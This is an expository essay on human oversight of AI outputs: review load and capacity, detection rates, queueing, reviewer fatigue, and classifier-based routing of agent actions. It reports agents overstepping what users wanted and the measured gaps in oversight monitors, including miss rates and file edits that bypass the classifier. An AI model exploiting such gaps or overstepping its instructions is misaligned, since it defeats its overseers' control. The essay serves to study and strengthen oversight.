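# Cutting the Review Load or Raising Review Capacity in Human Oversight of AI Outputs

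## Review load, review capacity and how oversight is measured

Human oversight of AI outputs means having people check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. The outputs can be code, medical reports, legal drafts, or individual commands that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) proposes to run. AI systems now produce this work faster than the people responsible for it can read it. An organisation can respond by changing what reaches reviewers or by changing how much reviewers can handle. Comparing the two approaches requires a common measure. The numbers of outputs reviewed and approved are the easiest figures to collect, but they are poor measures.

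### What a reviewer does

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool that searches head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist spots a false positive or a missed bleed, decides whether the mistake endangers the patient, and if so overrides the tool and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer tracks the pattern of errors over time, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. They define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe, so noticing an error helps only if the person who notices it has the power to act.

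Under the EU's AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk system should be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). A person with all these powers can still let faulty work through. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that simply adding a human to a decision process does not make the outcomes better.

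### Too hard to judge, and too much to judge

Much of the research on the subject starts from the problem that reviewers lack the skill to judge an AI system's output. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It therefore called for experiments on tasks that human specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and the AI systems of the day cannot. A reviewer without the necessary skill might still not know whether an output was right after a week of checking it.

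Oversight can also fall short when reviewers are able to understand each output but have too many to review. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that this is the central case. A project that must oversee many actions can spend only a small fraction of its total budget on human labour for each one, and that amount determines how subtle a fault reviewers can detect. Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go unnoticed if the entire project budget were spent examining it, but very plausible that a reviewer working within the practical budget would miss it. The distinction between having too many outputs to review and having outputs that are too hard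 to understand disappears in the extreme case, because an action that would take more than the whole budget to understand is, for practical purposes, one that nobody can understand.

A reply in the comments on the post narrows what it means to understand an action. The reviewer must be able to judge how good the action is, but need not know the best possible one. For example, an AI system told to fix a bug writes code, runs tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code base. The reviewer must rate the change and decide whether it does harm, such as by opening a security hole. That takes some knowledge of the code base, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change. The reviewer may also read the trace, which is the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results.

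Review capacity is also strained in training, where people label a model's behaviour as good or bad, as the LessWrong essay *Oversight assistants* describes. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the best plan may be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

This is a judgement of plausibility, not a measured result, and it assumes that the models are not much smarter than their reviewers. The further the models surpass their reviewers, the more of the problem is again that outputs are too hard to review. But the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points the same way. In that model, the cost of producing work with AI falls faster than the cost of having a person verify it, so for some tasks verification stops being worth the money even where it remains technically possible. Firms then deploy the work unverified rather than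 slow down.

### Load and capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the quantitative problem as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the human time it takes to review one of them at the required depth, and C the human time available for review in that period at that depth. Reviewers can do the whole job only if

V × L ≤ C

The left side is the review load and the right side the review capacity.

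Suppose an AI system produces V = 1,000 outputs a day, 20 of them faulty. A careful check takes L = 6 minutes, and reviewers recognise 80% of the faulty outputs they check this way. Together, the reviewers have C = 1,800 minutes a day. The load is V × L = 6,000 minutes, more than three times the capacity, so the reviewers can check only 1,800 / 6 = 300 outputs. Coverage, the share of outputs that a person reviews, is C / (V × L) = 0.3.

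Naito calls his inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the round numbers above are just as hypothetical. Real values of L are hard to determine because reading is only part of the work. Naito splits the time per output into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what kind of statement one is reading. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the figure is a temperature, but a page of generated text may mix facts, inferences and opinions, each with its own standard. Judgment means applying that standard, and response is whatever has to follow, such as a reasoned rejection or a software patch. Naito argues that more accurate models tend to reduce judgment time, largely because people check less when errors are rare, but do little to reduce the time spent on triage and response.

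The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, arrives at the same ratio and adds m, the share of checking that machines can do. In Naito's notation, the share of outputs checked becomes m + (1 − m) × C / (V × L), up to a maximum of one. With m = 0.2 and enough capacity for half the human load, that gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If volume doubles, the share drops to 0.4. When machines can do all the checking, m is one and human capacity no longer limits the share checked, so the limit applies only to outputs whose correctness a person has to judge.

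Shlegeris distinguishes two ways oversight can fall short. Throughput is too low when reviewers, at a given quality and budget, cannot produce enough judgements. Latency is too high when judgements arrive too late, so that agents sit idle waiting for clearance or a continuously trained model has to learn from stale feedback. A throughput problem becomes a latency problem once nobody is willing to release unread work. In the example, the queue would then grow by 700 outputs a day and hold 7,000 after ten days, which is more than 23 days of reading. Latency can also be too high when throughput is sufficient. If a team clears every output by evening, an agent that asked for permission at nine in the morning may still have waited all day.

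Remedies can act on either side of the inequality. Load-side measures reduce the number of outputs that reach reviewers or the work needed to check them. Examples include submission limits and routing, which uses a rule or a model's score to decide which outputs go to a person. Capacity-side measures change the number of reviewers or their hours, skill or tools. Naito makes much the same distinction and holds that the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable where load grows faster than capacity.

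Whether a tool cuts review load or raises review capacity depends on what the reviewer ends up judging. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, since software that cuts a check from 6 minutes to 3 lets the team read 600 outputs whether the gain is counted as a halved L or a doubled C. A tool that summarises long outputs raises capacity when the reviewer reads the summary and then uses it to work through the original. A reviewer who never opens the original is judging the summary instead. If the summary leaves out the faulty passage, no person sees the fault, and the tool has cut the load.

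### The share of faults caught

If the reviewers pick their 300 outputs at random, they draw on average 30% of the faulty ones, or 6 of the 20. They recognise 80% of those 6, or 4.8. So they catch 24% of the day's faults (4.8 of 20), and the other 15.2 pass.

Two quantities are at work. Reach (r) is the share of faulty outputs that get to a human reviewer. The detection rate (d) is the share of faulty outputs a reviewer recognises as faulty among those he or she reviews. Then

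share of faults caught = r × d = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The product cannot exceed either factor. If reach stayed at 0.3, flawless reviewers would raise the share caught from 24% to 30%. Unlimited time would raise it to 80% with no change in skill.

Reach equals coverage only when selection is random. If the 300 outputs happened to include 15 of the 20 faulty ones, coverage would still be 0.3, but reach would be 0.75 and the share caught 60%. The detection rate, d, also changes with the pace of review. The same team could look at all 1,000 outputs for 1.8 minutes each, which would raise r to one, and would catch more faults than by reviewing a random 300 if the faster check detected more than 24% of them. If detection were exactly proportional to time, the faster check would catch 0.8 × 1.8 / 6 = 24%, the same as the random sample. Checking everything quickly therefore catches more faults if most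 are visible in the first minute, but far fewer if recognising one takes six minutes of thought.

The measure counts every fault equally, regardless of how much harm it could do. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by the harm it averts. By that standard, a team that catches four cosmetic faults but misses a leaked password has done poorly, whatever its value of r × d.

It also leaves out false alarms, which are sound outputs that a reviewer flags or rejects as faulty. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber catches. Of the 300 outputs, 294 are sound. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of those raises about 15 false alarms a day against 4.8 catches, so about three in four rejections are mistaken. If each false alarm takes another 6 minutes to sort out, the team loses the time it would need for 15 reviews.

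A reviewer could even reach d = 1 by rejecting everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore uses signal detection theory, which separates two things that a raw detection rate combines. These are sensitivity, or how well a person can detect errors, and response bias, or how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge, although its overseers were language models, not people. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or violated one stated criterion, and the evidence of any violation was always visible. The researchers varied only how the evidence was labelled and how detailed an account of its own checking each recommendation included. Detection stayed above 99% across the five models, so by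 that measure alone all five were close to perfect. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%, while the two frontier models' rates barely changed.

Approval counts are even less informative. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects every fiftieth output without reading it would both approve 98%.

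Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring work to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its wrong advice.

Uncritical acceptance of this kind lowers d and leaves coverage unchanged, and one large test suggests how low d can go. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, though that could be because nearly all the commands were safe. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which a plainly dangerous command replaced one of the prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more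 prompts. Every planted command reached a person, so r was one and the share caught was 13.6%, lower than the 24% caught by the imaginary team that never opens 700 of its 1,000 outputs. The figures come from Anthropic's own post defending its decision to replace those prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects.

Coverage can also mislead within a single output. If two claims in a ten-claim report are false, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss both about 22% of the time. If the report is padded to 100 claims and only the same two are false, five random checks will miss both about 90% of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) formalizes this effect and finds it in experiments on two fact-checking datasets. The added claims make an unreliable document more likely to pass, and they make a pass weaker evidence that a document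 is reliable.

Ordinary records do not show any of this, because a missed fault looks the same as a correct approval. Later complaints and retractions are also an uncertain guide. Gan points out that they depend on how often problems arise, how often someone detects them and how often anyone then takes formal action. To estimate d, an organisation must already know whether some of the items are faulty. It can add faults of its own to the queue, as Naito recommends for periodic audits and as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

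## What happens when reviewers fall behind

### One company's code reviews

Most organisations have only their ordinary records to go by. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses such records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

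The company met the target in the tenth month. By April 2026 it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The pool of developers reviewing them was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The changes were also longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. V had tripled and L had probably risen too, so the review load may have grown more than the number of pull requests.

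The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that got only a silent approval stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before.

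These percentages don't show how much work people were still doing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares hold for early 2025, people commented on about 39 of the 100 and later on about 65 of the 310. Careful review therefore grew by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, but most of the additional pull requests did not get it. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

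The company recovered its speed by sending a smaller share of changes through careful review, and the delays fit this account. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more, and that threshold later fell. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

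The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix within the next two weeks. He et al. take these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

They are right to stop there, because developers can only revert a faulty change if someone notices the fault. If 4 in every 100 changes are faulty and developers soon notice half of them, they revert two. If 6 are faulty and developers notice only a third, they still revert two. Developers may also repair a fault without reverting the change. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers did not have the company's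 issue tracker, so they could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. The data also omit service incidents and cover too short a period to show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

These records show neither reach nor the detection rate. If the company let only trivial changes skip human review, more than 68% of the faulty changes may have reached a person. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing, or may not have read it at all. Whether the AI reviewers that took over find real faults is a separate question.

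The study also provides stronger evidence about output than about review. To estimate how AI affects output, He and colleagues compared each developer's work before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers over the same months. Adoption was not random, but they could check that adopters' output had not already been rising. For review coverage, they only describe a single company-wide series, which cannot separate the effect of rising volume from that of management decisions, such as the automatic approvals the company introduced late in the period. All the data come from one company, which had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories.

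### How faster drafts can lengthen the queue

At this company, the volume of work outgrew the reviewers' capacity. But a queue can also get longer even if AI reduces the average human time per task and the number of tasks stays the same. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how. Tasks arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and join a queue for a team that supplies C hours of human attention per hour. People either do a task by hand or review an AI draft, which takes almost no human time to produce.

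Review removes some of the errors in a draft. Let t be the hours a reviewer spends on it (Bartolucci and Vivo call this r, which here already stands for reach). The probability that an error remains afterwards is

p(t) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κt)

Here p0 is the probability of an error before review, p∞ is the part of that probability that no amount of review removes, and κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds the rest. Each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before. With the invented values p0 = 30%, p∞ = 5% and κ = 3.2 per hour, the chance of an error is 10% after half an hour of review and 16% after a quarter of an hour. The detection rate is 1 − p(t)/p0, so the half-hour review catches about two-thirds of the errors and the quarter-hour review catches a little under half.

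An error that escapes review causes rework later. The total human time for a task, T, is therefore t if no error escapes and t + R if one does, where R is the time needed for the rework. On average, T is t + p(t) × (average rework). The formula leaves out the extra time for repairing errors that the reviewer catches, so it slightly understates the human time the AI route takes.

The average wait before anyone starts on a task then follows from a standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

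W = λ × (average of T²) / (2C × (C − λ × average of T))

The bracket in the denominator is the team's spare capacity, and as it shrinks towards zero the wait grows without limit. The numerator contains the average of the squared task times because long tasks lengthen the wait in two ways. A 4.5-hour task is nine times as likely as a half-hour task to be in progress when new work arrives, and the new work then waits nine times as long, on average, for it to finish.

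Suppose that 0.8 tasks arrive per hour and that C = 1. By hand, every task takes exactly one hour, so T and T² both average 1:

W = 0.8 × 1 / (2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 2.0 hours

With AI drafts, each task takes half an hour of review, and one in ten comes back for another four hours. Nine tasks in ten therefore take 0.5 hours and the tenth takes 4.5. The average time is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.9 hours, which is less than before. The average of the squares is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 20.25 = 2.25, which is more than double. So

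W = 0.8 × 2.25 / (2 × (1 − 0.72)) ≈ 3.2 hours

The team is now busy 72% of the time instead of 80%, yet the average task waits 60% longer. A manager who looked only at the average time per task would conclude that the workflow had sped up.

Whether AI drafting shortens the wait depends on how busy the team is. With these numbers, it does so once more than about 0.93 tasks arrive per hour, because the manual team is then so close to its limit that even a small time saving shortens the wait considerably. At 1.05 tasks per hour, the manual queue would grow without limit, and the team could keep up only by using AI for at least 48% of its tasks. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand, however fast the AI drafts.

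With the error curve above, cutting review from half an hour to a quarter of an hour would lengthen the wait from 3.2 hours to about 4.3 and let more errors escape. The average human time would stay at about 0.9 hours, because extra rework would take up the time saved. If the escaped errors affect customers or another department, the review team never sees the consequences, and its records would show half an hour per task and an average wait of ten minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that measuring this way makes the AI route look artificially cheap.

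### Why a busy reviewer checks less

In the example every draft gets the same amount of review. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask what a rational reviewer would do if free to choose. After a quick look, the reviewer puts the probability of an error at π, going by clues such as vague citations or missing calculations. An error that escapes costs K. An hour of review costs θ, because everything else in the queue has to wait for it. For simplicity they now assume that enough review would remove any error, so the reviewer picks the t that minimises

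θt + Kπe^(−κt)

Review initially reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ. Starting is worthwhile only if this rate exceeds θ, so π must exceed θ/(κK). Once the reviewer has started, it is best to stop when the remaining risk falls to the same threshold.

As the queue fills, each minute of review causes more delay, which raises θ and therefore the threshold. More drafts then go through unread, and more risk remains in those that are reviewed. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, risky drafts become more common, which fills the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to about 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error would get about 31 minutes of review before the change and none after it, even though more drafts now need review.

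This result comes from a model whose parameters were chosen for illustration, not estimated from any workplace. Bartolucci and Vivo say that θ plausibly rises with load, but that this does not follow automatically from their equations. The reviewers in the model also weigh the full consequences of an escaped error. Real reviewers whose managers judge them on speed may set K much lower, and would then check even less.

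Interviews give the model some support. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who work with AI agents, participants described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. When time was short, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the output. That is roughly what the threshold rule predicts. But some accounts suggested that people had relaxed their oversight without noticing at the time, which a theory of deliberate choice does not explain.

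### What practitioners report

The threshold rule also works only if reviewers can tell risky drafts from safe ones at a glance. Many software developers doubt that they can. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review and had language models label the claims in a sample of 3,100. The researchers then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a causal map of 26 factors and 67 links.

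One reported mechanism is that AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional, which developers say makes them less wary. In the queueing model, the reviewer's estimate of π falls while the true risk stays the same, so a faulty draft can fall below the threshold even when there is plenty of time to check it. Some developers instead report that, after seeing an AI tool give different results from one run to the next, they read everything it produces with suspicion, which slows them down.

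Another problem is that reviewers may not know what AI-written code was meant to do. They can ask a colleague about code the colleague wrote, but with AI-written code there may be nobody to ask, so they have to work out its purpose before judging whether the code serves it. This takes time, and developers describe it as draining. Some faults also become impossible to recognise, since code can be wrong only relative to some purpose.

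Heavy load also wears reviewers down. Developers say they skim when too much arrives, and lose the motivation to review properly when it keeps arriving. If a team responds by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, the reviewers spend more of the day on work that many of them enjoy less. So doubling review hours may not double C, because C counts only time spent at the required depth.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Careful review is one way a team learns how its software works. A team that skims this month understands less of the code next month, so each later review takes longer or finds less. (Reviewers may also lose general reviewing skill, not just knowledge of one code base.) If this is right, falling behind is partly self-sustaining, and a temporary surge in volume could do lasting damage.

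These claims are all practitioners' beliefs, and the researchers present their map as a theory for others to test. Public posts over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of them. The polish and lost-intent mechanisms matter most for choosing a remedy because giving reviewers more time fixes neither.

### Fatigue and habit

Psychologists have studied declining attention since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the first major laboratory studies to Norman Mackworth in 1948. In his best-known test, observers watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in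 *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

A tired observer may have lost sensitivity to signals, or may only have become less willing to report them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that either change lowers the detection rate, and that the usual tasks produce too few false alarms to tell the two apart. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decline is a loss of willingness, caused by declining motivation and effort. If so, instructing tired reviewers to flag anything doubtful might recover many of the missed faults, though it would also produce more false alarms. Reviewers who can no longer see the faults would need to rest or be replaced.

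The largest study of professionals at work did not find the decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Two of the study's 360 specialists independently examined each woman's images. Over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, the specialists' rate of finding cancers did not change. They became faster, from about 74 seconds per case to about 55, and called back fewer women for further tests (3.2% instead of 4.7%). Easier cases at the end of a batch cannot explain this, because in one arm of the trial the two specialists read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern.

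An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, did find that cancer detection fell slightly, by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by much more. Even so, an hour or two of reviewing need not do much harm when trained specialists look for a familiar kind of target and choose their own pace and breaks. Few people who approve an AI agent's commands work under such conditions. In Anthropic's test, the prompts came in the middle of other work, and people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. That result looks more like the laboratory pattern and is a reason for escalation rules to allow for fatigue.

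Reviewers may also become less strict over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

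Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers put in less effort after many good experiences. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Better code would also earn more approvals and give reviewers less to comment on, so the fall in comments does not establish habituation. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that figure includes both time in the queue and time spent reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists stronger signs of declining attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Detecting either sign requires a record of active reading time.

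Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the level for human-written code. This is compatible with Yu's finding about the depth of each review, since more changes may be getting a human review while the average review becomes shallower. Agarwal and colleagues caution that agent-written changes get independent review more or less often than human-written ones depending on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

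### Rare faults

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when they are rested and have enough time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

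Part of the cause seems to be habit. A person who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row gives that answer sooner and needs stronger evidence to give a different one. Attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

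The effect has proved hard to remove. One group of researchers tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only remedy that raised detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms.

Pooling several people's judgements does not always help either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), crowds missed more targets when targets were rarer, just as individuals did. Adding judgements usually lowered the crowd's miss rate, but not in one condition where 10% of items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them. Majority voting explains this exception, because if three people each independently miss a fault 60% of the time, their majority vote will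 miss it about 65% of the time.

Much of this research used images, where a target is obvious once someone looks at it. A fault in code may take minutes of reasoning to recognise, so the effect could be much larger or smaller there. If it does carry over, better AI will make its reviewers worse at catching the faults that remain. Suppose a model improves until 10 of its 1,000 daily outputs are faulty instead of 20, and people still review every output. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 60% because faults have become rarer, reviewers miss four faults a day both before and after the improvement.

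## Choosing which outputs people read

A team that can read only 300 of 1,000 outputs sees about 30% of the faulty ones if it picks at random. If it can guess which outputs are faulty, it can raise that share without adding reviewers or hurrying them. Routing means trying to send those outputs to reviewers, and the makers of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now let software make most of the decisions about what people read.

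### Scores and thresholds

A router gives each output a score that should rise with the chance that the output is faulty, the harm it could do, or both. The organisation sets a threshold, and a person reads the outputs that score above it. The rest pass unread, unless they break a fixed rule (by trying to delete a production database, for example), in which case the system blocks them automatically.

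Suppose a router sends the team in the running example 300 outputs that include 16 of the day's 20 faulty ones. Reach is 16/20 = 0.8. If the reviewers still recognise 80% of the faults they see, then

share of faults caught = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The team catches 12.8 faults a day instead of 4.8, in the same 1,800 minutes. Reviewers overlook 3.2 faults in the outputs they read and miss 4 more in the 700 they don't read. They may catch even more than 12.8, because about 5% of the outputs they read are now faulty instead of 2%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

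A team can set the threshold by capacity or by cost. Setting it by capacity means ranking the outputs and reading the top 300. The load then never exceeds what the team can do, but on a bad day riskier outputs pass unread. Setting it by cost means reading an output whenever

p × d × K > c

where p is the probability that the output is faulty, K the harm an escaped fault does and c the cost of one review. If a fault costs $500, six minutes of review cost $6 and d is 0.8, reading pays once p exceeds 1.5%. This resembles the threshold in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, except that the organisation fixes it in advance and does not leave it to a reviewer with a full queue. The standard stays constant but the load does not. If volume doubles, a team that can read 300 outputs may receive 600. When more outputs regularly clear the bar than the team can read, it is too small for the stakes, and moving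 the threshold only hides that.

### Where the score comes from

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own confidence. A language model computes a probability for each small piece of text it produces, so the probability of a short label is available without extra computation. A long report or a program has no single probability of this kind. One substitute is to run the model several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning.

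A score can also be based only on what would happen if the output were wrong. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. They say people should still see actions that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar, or directed outside the organisation, and those in which the system has little confidence.

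A third source is a separate classifier, a model whose only job is to judge the output of another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a router that combines a classifier with rules about reversibility:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do actions that the user has allowed in advance by a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and undo them later.
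3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no under instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for another way. Only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, does the system turn to a person.

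Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these, and the two together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate of the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The second check therefore prevents about 810 needless interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions but lets more dangerous actions through. If people had read everything the quick check flagged, they would have seen about 93% of the dangerous actions, along with about 850 of every 10,000 harmless ones.

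OpenAI built a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and run without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. A second model reviews them instead and denies seven. In four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and the other three end with a question to a person. On synthetic cases in which an agent oversteps its instructions, the reviewing model refused 90.3%.

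Both systems remove nearly all of a reviewer's queue rather than just sorting it, so people review almost none of the outputs. It then matters whether the classifier does better than the people it replaces. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the dangerous commands it had shown to paid testers. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, against the testers' 13.6%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

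That comparison used obvious dangers and people who mostly clicked through prompts. Anthropic's engineers write that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for a user who carefully checks every action, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also reports that, among sessions its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

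*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17%, partly because file edits never reach the classifier. Tasks designed to be hard give little evidence about the miss rate in ordinary use. The finding about file edits matters more because it concerns the rule in step 2, and a better classifier would not help with actions it never receives.

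### When the score is a poor guide

A fixed threshold works only if a given score keeps the same meaning. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (Yorke, 2026) shows how badly a threshold can work when nobody has checked the calibration.

Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled these questions. She compared eight set-ups of the model, which varied, for example, the examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering. All eight were about equally accurate, matching 68.2% to 70.3% of the human labels. She then applied the same hypothetical routing rule to each set-up, sending an output to a person if the probability of the most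 likely topic, read at a chosen point in the model's answer, was below 0.99.

The rule would have sent 41.0% of outputs to reviewers in one set-up and 0.9% in another. In the default set-up it flagged 36.0%, and labels matched the human coding in 83.6% of the outputs left unread, compared with 69.6% overall. Based on these figures, reviewers would have seen about 65% of the mismatched labels, many more than in a random draw of the same size. In the set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning, they would have seen between 1% and 2% of the mismatches.

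When a model reasons first, the software may read off the probability before the model gives its final answer, in which case the number measures something other than the model's confidence in that answer. The collapse therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. An organisation could make this programming mistake for months without noticing, because a short review queue would not look like a problem.

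A badly calibrated score can still be used to pick the top 300 outputs for people to read if it ranks outputs in roughly the right order, because only the order matters. With step-by-step reasoning, however, nearly every score was close to one, including those of mismatched labels, so the scores were of little use for ranking.

Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs in Yorke's experiment, so it gives neither a detection rate nor an accuracy figure for the model and reviewer combined. A mismatch with the coders' label is also not always the model's mistake. The coders and five of the set-ups filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while the other three set-ups chose social welfare, which is just as defensible.

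### Faults the scorer shares with the producer

Disagreement between runs also misses errors that every run makes. Yorke's eight set-ups disagreed on the labels for 291 of the 1,199 questions they all answered. A router that sent only those questions to reviewers would have caught a little under half of the default set-up's mismatches with the human coders. For another 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one, so the router would have rated these questions among the safest and skipped them.

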